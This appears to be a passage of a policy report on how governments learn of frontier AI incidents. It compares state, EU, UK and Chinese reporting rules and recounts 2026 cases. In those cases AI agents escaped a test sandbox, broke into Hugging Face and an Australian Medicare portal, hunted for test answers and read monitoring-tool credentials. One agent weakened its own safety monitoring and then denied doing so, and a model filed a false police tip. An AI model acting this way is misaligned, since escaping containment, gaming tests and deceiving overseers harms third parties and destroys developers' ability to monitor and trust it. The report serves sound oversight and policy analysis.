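| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
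|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Same | Same | Over $10^{25}$, with exceptions |
| Yearly revenue for most duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
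| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | None on a fixed schedule |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Similar to California's | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

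A rule of thumb for the first threshold is that training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion values and 15 trillion word fragments needs about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Computation is easy to count but is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less of it could no longer be covered by the state laws at all.

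The state laws address catastrophes, which California defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, through certain causes. These include a model helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or violent crime by itself, or escaping its developer's control. New York and Illinois cover the same risks. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and a report on each new model it releases. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its promises binding but also gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

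California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the values that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

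The fourth kind is the only one that requires a report before anybody is hurt. It does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke deception. It requires the developer to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, much as the leader of the CDC's influenza team had to judge whether a contaminated sample was worth reporting. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and stole files would usually fall outside all four kinds, unless it had also deceived its developer in a sufficiently alarming way.

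California's 15-day deadline is shorter than the 47 days it took for news of the influenza accident to reach the CDC's leaders, but it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If a model successfully deceived its developer, the deadline would not start, just as it would not have started for the live anthrax that Dugway failed to detect. New York and Illinois shorten only the delay between discovery and notification.

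California's Office of Emergency Services then becomes another step in the reporting chain. It may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to pass on any particular one. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary without company names. Unless an alert official calls them sooner, political leaders could learn of a serious event only as one item in an annual total, like the minister whose official filed the cracked centrifuge under "minor equipment faults".

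The law also lets the public report incidents, and it forbids developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So concealment is an offence in California, which it was not for much of the history in earlier sections. But the penalty is small. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. Damage to the company's reputation would probably worry its managers more than the Californian fine.

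Illinois goes further on checking by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must hand over whatever the auditor reasonably needs, but may insist that sensitive documents be read on the developer's premises. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report, and state officials can ask to see the rest.

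The Illinois audit checks only whether the company wrote and followed the procedures the law requires, not whether its models are safe. Dugway's staff appeared to have followed their written procedures for more than a decade while sending out live anthrax. A procedural audit can reveal that a company skipped its own tests, but it is much less likely to reveal that the tests don't work.

### Which employees may speak

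Employees can tell a government things that officials would not have known to ask about. California's strongest whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem. Developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company and make sure the concerns reach its leaders.

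Critics of the law say this group is too small. Other employees in California are protected when they report a suspected violation of the law, but much dangerous conduct could be legal. Suppose an engineer who builds data-processing software notices a model quietly copying files it does not need. If the engineer has no role in safety and the company has broken no rule, the special protection does not apply. It also does not cover outside contractors who test the model.

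The CDC's contaminated influenza sample gives the critics some support, since other researchers, not safety staff, exposed it. A company could still reasonably fear that a very broad right to report would encourage staff without the relevant knowledge to send trade secrets to officials over a misunderstanding. The law could address that fear by limiting who may receive a report, as it already does, rather than who may make one.

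Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act. The state's general employment law protects workers who report a substantial danger to the public, including those at AI companies, but they have no channel designed for AI concerns. Illinois copies California's narrow category but also bars retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation of its act in good faith. Because the provision does not specify who must receive the disclosure, it may protect an employee who talks to a newspaper.

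European employees can use the AI Office's reporting tool, and the European Union's whistleblower directive protects staff whose contracts fall under EU law. Most of the leading developers' researchers work in the United States or Britain, so the directive doesn't protect many of the people who see new models first.

### The European AI Office

The European Union has the strongest legal claim to information. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers whose general-purpose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the act's code of practice. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies with the act in another way.

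A developer that signed the code gives the AI Office its safety framework. Before it puts a new model on the European market, it also submits a detailed report on the model's design and abilities, the tests it ran, the protections it added, and its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. California requires a public summary of risk assessments for each new release, but not a confidential report of this kind.

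The code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days before release and suitable access to the model, which may include its internal calculations and a version with few safeguards. Developers should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model. They may skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a judgement the developer makes first.

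Europe's definition of a reportable event is wider than California's. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Until an incident is resolved, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and they must submit a final report giving the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. These follow-up reports could be more useful than the first one. Du Pont's first explanation of the trouble at P-reactor, for example, accounted for only about half of it.

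Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can examine a model, including its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a risk. The office can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model, and the Commission can impose fines.

On paper, this is close to independent inspection. But the powers were only four months old in December 2026, and an office entitled to read source code still needs people who know what to look for. Similarly, South Africa's generals had complete authority over Project Coast but learned very little about its chemistry.

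### Britain's borrowed view

The UK's AI Security Institute has more expertise and money than its American counterpart but no comparable legal right to examine companies' models. The government set it up after an international AI safety summit in 2023. It tests new models by agreement with the companies, often before release, and looks for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

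In September 2026 this arrangement proved fragile. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and said access was initially limited to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it still had strong relationships with every frontier AI developer and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

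The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, attributes this to the Telegraph, and neither the White House nor the companies had commented. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still considered it unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

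British officials had little recourse against the September request because the companies are American and the US government asked first. The request did not require anyone to deceive Britain. The institute can still test a model after it goes on sale, as anyone can, but it would then find any danger at the same time as people who might exploit it.

### China's registers

China's rules focus on the content AI services provide to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public an AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people have had to do a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The regulator has registered hundreds of services and publishes lists of them. It can also inspect providers, which must then explain where their training data came from and how their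 algorithms work, and give the inspectors technical help.

The register lets the government know who is operating, which is what Stupak wanted for American biological laboratories in 2007. But the tests companies must pass deal largely with forbidden content, especially political content, so a good result is little help in judging whether a model would deceive its developer. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

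In China, a 2017 law obliges every organisation to assist national intelligence work, and a developer would find it hard to refuse an official who asked to see an unreleased model. Outsiders don't know how often officials ask, or whether the answers reach anyone who could interpret them. The Soviet state had even more power over its laboratories, but Gorbachev still depended on the Defence Ministry to tell him what they were doing.

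### Models that only the company uses

Internal deployment is the largest gap in what governments can see. Most of the duties described above take effect when a company is about to release a model. The American 30-day review period, for example, is counted back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may never trigger the review.

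The same model can be more dangerous inside the company that built it than outside. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, because their researchers need them. An internal AI agent may also have permission to change the company's own software or start training a new model, which a customer's chatbot can't do, and it may direct other AI systems with little human supervision. Internal models also influence what the company later releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude actively helps design its successor.

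In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and identified three gaps. One is uncertainty about when the rules apply. The California and New York laws mention internal use, but they attach some duties to models that a company uses "extensively", a word neither law defines. The European act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems built only for scientific research. An AI agent that runs a developer's experiments could arguably belong in either category. The company decides first which one applies, and a regulator that doesn't know the system exists can't dispute the decision.

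Another gap is that internal models can change faster than companies report on them. A released model usually has a version number, and customers complain if it suddenly behaves differently, so there is a natural moment to test it. But a company can retrain an internal model every week, connect it to new tools, and give it wider permissions without announcing a new version. Under the European code, developers must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. Companies send California summaries every three months, or on another schedule they arrange with the state. If a company on the quarterly schedule starts using a model at a random point in the quarter, the next summary is due about six and a half weeks later on average, and at most thirteen.

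The third gap is that the summaries are the company's own account of its risk assessments, without the underlying test results, and officials have no other source to compare them with. New York will require developers to register, so its officials will know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running internally. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

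Their paper compares the wording of laws rather than what regulators have received, so it can't show how much the companies leave out. It also predates the Illinois act and the start of European enforcement. Developers have good reasons to watch a powerful internal model, which could damage the company's software or leak its secrets before it harmed anyone else. Some companies have also published accounts of internal failures that no law clearly required them to disclose. The European duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, so it could cover an accident that happens before release if the developer notices it and accepts that the rules apply.

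But a developer could build a model, use it for six months to speed up its own research, and then replace it without ever selling it. The NSA would have no release to review, Britain's testers could examine the model only if invited, and the AI Office would receive no market report. Unless the company recognised a critical safety incident, California would receive only two summaries, both written by the company.

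## How long did governments take to learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government data portal and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to an American police force. The Australian prime minister's office learned of the portal break-in after three months. American authorities learned of the attack on Hugging Face much sooner because the company detected it, but at first nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

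### Ninety-two days in Australia

The Australian dates are unusually well documented. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

OpenAI had been giving an experimental model research questions to teach it to find and interpret published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The agent had trouble finding the answer. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible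 for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Early on 19 June it got into the portal without permission and took both public and non-public data. (Albanese, the prime minister, gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

The damage was small. OpenAI and the government both said the agent had not seen anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it.

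| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 84 |
| Staff confirm that the security flaw is real | 15 September | 88 |
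| The prime minister's office hears of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |
| OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 22 September | 95 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Neither did Services Australia, even though it owned the portal, or the country's security agencies. OpenAI began searching its old training and test runs only after the Hugging Face attack became public in July, about a month after the Medicare breach. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and took about three weeks to find the breach. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might never have checked.

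OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It later explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. But the account it emailed on 10 September was still wrong on one point. OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). Gibson reports that the company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published 18 days later, acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials.

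Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The director of the CDC's influenza division had made the same mistake of not sharing partial information in 2014.

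OpenAI also chose a slow way to report the incident. It wrote to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Researchers who find a flaw in a website normally write to an inbox like this, but OpenAI was also reporting a break-in by its own model, and it could have telephoned instead.

OpenAI also had a chance to tell the government in person. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Nothing published so far establishes whether Altman withheld the news or had not yet heard it himself, some weeks after OpenAI's security team had written it down.

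### The nine days inside the government

Services Australia checked its tip inbox once a day. The email arrived in the early hours of a Thursday, and staff saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it about four days later.

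Each of these steps is easy to defend, because an agency has to check tips from the public before it alarms a prime minister, and this tip did not look like an emergency. But Services Australia reportedly did not contact OpenAI until 22 September, twelve days after the company had emailed to offer a briefing. Gallagher said officials had been unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them, according to the Associated Press story *'Expressed my disappointment'* (Fortune, 2026). So the government took 95 days to get an account it trusted, and it could have had one sooner if it had accepted OpenAI's offer promptly.

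The prime minister's office learned of the breach about five days before the public did. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. They may have been concerned mainly about press coverage, but there was also a good reason to wait a little, since an announcement could have drawn other intruders to the portal. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

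### Hugging Face catches the intruder

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

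The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a Hugging Face co-founder quoted in *Reuters* (2026), Digi.no's Norwegian account of the news agency's reporting. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not say whose. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more powerful unreleased model.

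For at least some of those five days, OpenAI was silent because it did not know what its agent had done. Reuters' sources, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) puts the delay at about a week. The American government therefore knew of the attack before OpenAI did.

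OpenAI staff, however, had already seen signs of trouble. The company published a technical report on 26 August, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) sets out the dates. In late May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the company's network, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

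Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over users' accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, almost two months before the main attack.

The on-call staff's decision in June resembles Vaughan's account of NASA's engineers, who saw damage they had not expected, studied it and carried on with the flights. The staff did not hide the alarm and traced its cause, but they didn't think it was serious enough to interrupt the work. They may also have found the behaviour less surprising because the test was meant to make the models hack.

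On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, the agents exploited a weakness in OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alarm. With those credentials exposed, OpenAI has reason to be less sure that it will notice the next incident.

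### Why American law did not clearly require a report

Of the three state laws on frontier AI developers, only California's was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that all three would probably not have covered the attack, because they define a critical safety incident in the same way.

The attack hurt nobody and did limited damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena consider each of the conditions for that kind separately.

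The agents had to use deception against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they had, without trying to hide it. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.

The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether its models would deceive it and attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording of the law better.

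Finally, the incident had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet. The attack showed that the models could do a great deal by themselves, but almost every improvement in AI shows something similar, and stealing a test answer is very different from causing mass casualties.

California's officials reached the same practical conclusion, saying that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was saying that the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

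Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that these laws don't require a company to report an incident until it has determined whether a model deceived anyone and how dangerous that was. A government wants the report so that it can answer those questions itself.

Even a clear duty to report the Medicare breach would not have helped Australia much. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but it would have gone to California's emergency office, which has no duty to pass it on to a foreign government. Reports also need to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

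It is not clear what OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, or when. Constantin reported that Europe's rules might not cover the unreleased model, which OpenAI's technical report identified as the main driver of the intrusion. The rules would more clearly apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The office had no power to enforce its rules until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, so it could not have fined the company for a late report in July. The Medicare agent also ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the rules might not cover that model either.

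### A false tip in Philadelphia

At the Sydney hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites. He added that it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any. Pearlman took this as an indirect criticism of OpenAI.

Three days later, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

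One of these incidents happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026).

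This doesn't quite contradict what Orr told the Australians. He was talking about the time between discovering a breach and reporting it, while the two months include the time Anthropic took to discover what its model had done. The police had a different problem from Services Australia. They already had the tip, but only Anthropic could tell them that an AI model had written it. If a detective had taken it seriously, he or she could have wasted a good deal of work on a murder case in those two months.

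### OpenAI's published cases

In mid-September, OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A June incident first disclosed in mid-October was at least three and a half months old. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company added a more recent case, in which an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

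The list will probably grow, since Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Because the company is now searching records it had not examined before, a longer list would not necessarily mean that its agents were getting worse. Anthropic and Meta seem to have searched their records too. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both companies disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

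When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had incidents they had not disclosed, which soon proved true of Meta. Governments still cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents has had none or has not looked for them.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

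| Incident | Time for the company to notice | Time to tell | Time inside government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | 54 days | 29 days | 9 days | 92 days, until the prime minister's office knew |
| Hugging Face, July | About a week | A few days | Not known | 10 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI's public statement |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | About two months, including the time to tell | Included in the previous figure | None | About two months, until the police knew |

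In the Medicare case, about 59% of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice the breach, 32% from its slowness to report it, and 10% from the government's own handling. Most of the recent argument has been about slow reporting. If Australia had had a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's that covered this breach, the total would have fallen from 92 days to 66. If OpenAI had instead noticed the breach within a day but taken just as long to report it, the total would have been 39 days, so better monitoring would have saved about twice as much time as the deadline.

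OpenAI still deserves more blame for the 29 days than their share of the delay suggests. After 12 August it knew that its model had broken into a government system, and it decided to wait. Before then, it could not report a breach it had not found, and finding one agent's misconduct among billions of runs is difficult. The wait was also by far the easiest part of the delay to remove, because notifying people sooner requires no new technology. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify the people affected immediately and keep them updated.

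The Hugging Face figures look much better, but they depend on when OpenAI is taken to have first known of the problem. If that was when it linked the attack to its own test, it took about a week to notice and only a few days to disclose the attack. If it was late May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, about eight weeks passed before it said anything publicly. The first date is fairer for judging how quickly OpenAI reported the attack, which had not yet happened in late May. But the May date is fairer for judging how quickly it reported the underlying danger, and a government would have found a warning then more useful than an explanation in July.

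None of this shows that either company concealed an incident the way the Soviet Union did with its denials or the CIA did with its shellfish toxin. OpenAI's month of silence about Medicare comes closest, but OpenAI then reported itself to a government that had not noticed the incident.

### More than the law required, but too late

The companies can fairly say that they disclosed more than American law clearly required. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI's technical report went much further than the brief summary that a state law would have required. The company disclosed warnings its staff had missed, and said that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their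 surroundings, which may have made the behaviour more likely. In July, Arnold and Llerena had asked whether there had been similar incidents before the attack. OpenAI answered that question in its report five weeks later, even though the answer reflected badly on the company.

Officials complained more about when and how the companies disclosed the incidents than about how much they disclosed. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House task force announced that companies must report incidents immediately. The officials are right that 29 days was too long, and OpenAI has admitted it. Their other complaints are weaker, since the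 Australian government took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office and nearly two weeks to ask OpenAI what had happened.

Under the simple model of a laboratory's choice, OpenAI might have been expected not to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, since reporting was sure to be expensive and the government had shown no sign of finding the breach by itself. The company reported it anyway, which is some evidence of good faith. The evidence is not conclusive, because the chance of discovery had risen by then. State attorneys general had asked OpenAI in August to preserve its internal documents, and Alabama's had sent it a subpoena about Hugging Face, so somebody might well have found the breach in the company's files.

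The response to OpenAI's incidents will also affect what other companies decide to report. OpenAI has faced a subpoena, a parliamentary hearing and weeks of bad headlines, mostly over incidents it documented itself. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Requiring all developers to report would at least put them in the same position. Until then, as Arnold and Llerena warn, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less, and a developer that never searches its old test runs will have nothing to disclose.

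## How far do the lessons of state laboratories apply to private AI companies?

The governments in the earlier cases owned or funded their laboratories and could decide who ran them, but still misjudged what was happening inside. Governments don't own frontier AI developers and can't choose their staff or set their budgets, so they probably know even less about these companies than they knew about their own laboratories.

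That conclusion also assumes that owning a laboratory helps a government find out what happens there. If ownership makes no difference, or makes finding out harder, then not owning AI companies doesn't put governments at a disadvantage in overseeing them.

### Does ownership help?

In 1977 the political scientists Wilson and Rachal asked whether a government can regulate itself. They doubted it, and suggested that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave day-to-day management in private hands. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested the idea on American environmental law, which applies the same rules to public and private bodies that do the same work. They compared publicly and privately owned facilities, covering about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking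 Water Act.

Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015). Regulators were also less likely to punish the public facilities severely.

The water utilities are a closer parallel to a laboratory that has to report on itself. They commit a "monitoring violation" when they fail to take enough samples, analyse them properly or report problems on time. A missing report is usually the management's fault, whereas a polluted river can make even a well-run utility's water unsafe. Public utilities committed about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than comparable private ones, and the average for all utilities was 0.69.

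Konisky and Teodoro attribute the difference to what a regulator can threaten. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy. A private company can lose customers and investors. It can also often raise its prices to pay for compliance, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money.

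The gap for power plants and hospitals was only about one percentage point. The study also counts only violations that the authorities knew about, so it can't show how many each side hid. Konisky warned against simple conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that motives other than money may make some managers respond more strongly to regulators. A water company is also very different from a secret weapons laboratory. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a government sees more of what it owns. History therefore doesn't show that governments must know less about AI companies than they knew about their own laboratories.

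### The case against using this history

A critic could go further and argue that we can learn almost nothing about AI companies from state laboratories. The known cases are all failures, and most come from wartime or Cold War weapons programmes. The state ordered people in those programmes to keep quiet, so it is unsurprising that news travelled badly. The laboratories also had a single customer, which needed their product too much to stop buying it. An AI company has to keep its customers and investors, and people it injures can sue it. The CDC's influenza accident involved the least military secrecy of the earlier cases, and news of it reached the top in weeks, compared with years at Savannah River.

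*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) makes a related criticism of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb does its damage directly, while much of the expected harm from AI would come later, from people misusing models that companies had released to the public, a step that has no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

Much of this is right, and it rules out claiming that AI companies will deceive governments as often as the Soviet Defence Ministry did. But secrecy orders don't explain all the failures. Dugway missed live anthrax because its tests were poor. The influenza team leader was free to report the accident but thought there was nothing to report. In 2026 OpenAI, a commercial company, similarly took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

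Commercial pressure doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Compared to private firms, government agencies are more likely to violate regulations* (2015), Konisky and Teodoro's summary of their research, opens with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had competitors, millions of customers and several regulators, but it still sold diesel cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests.

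### Who else is watching

Outsiders can see much more of an AI company than they could of a Soviet institute. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents on its systems, and Amazon reportedly warned American officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many models run on, may become "quasi-regulators". But customers and outside researchers see only what a company releases, and a rival that reports a fault may have reasons to exaggerate it.

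Staff at AI companies can also leave and say why. According to *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), Jacob Coxon announced in the autumn of 2026 that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic, responded publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Vladimir Pasechnik, by contrast, had to defect to Britain before he could speak as freely about his work.

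But the public may not know whether to believe such warnings. Coxon felt he had to deny that they were a marketing stunt. Ackerman, who wants the government to seize the companies without compensation, complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and can't tell whether the researchers are describing a real danger or advertising their product. A general warning also gives officials little to act on. The list of thirty incidents at Savannah River led to a Senate hearing within a day because it described particular events that somebody could check.

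Computers can make past events easier to reconstruct. Because nobody had taken notes, the CDC had to use door and freezer records to work out what its influenza scientist had done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of old training and test runs. An official with access to such records could learn about an event that nobody had noticed at the time. But the records belong to the company, which decides how long to keep them and whether to search them.

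AI companies also mostly work without state secrecy, though that could change. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind American nuclear secrecy, as a "ready precedent" for letting government agencies classify sensitive AI research, including research by private companies. Classification would be meant to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it, but it could also stop a worried engineer from talking to a journalist, or to a member of Congress who lacks the right clearance.

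Researchers who study the nuclear precedent disagree about how useful such secrecy is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to think through its decisions. It also cites Ord's point that Soviet spies got through security at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs.

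### Harder to inspect than a reactor

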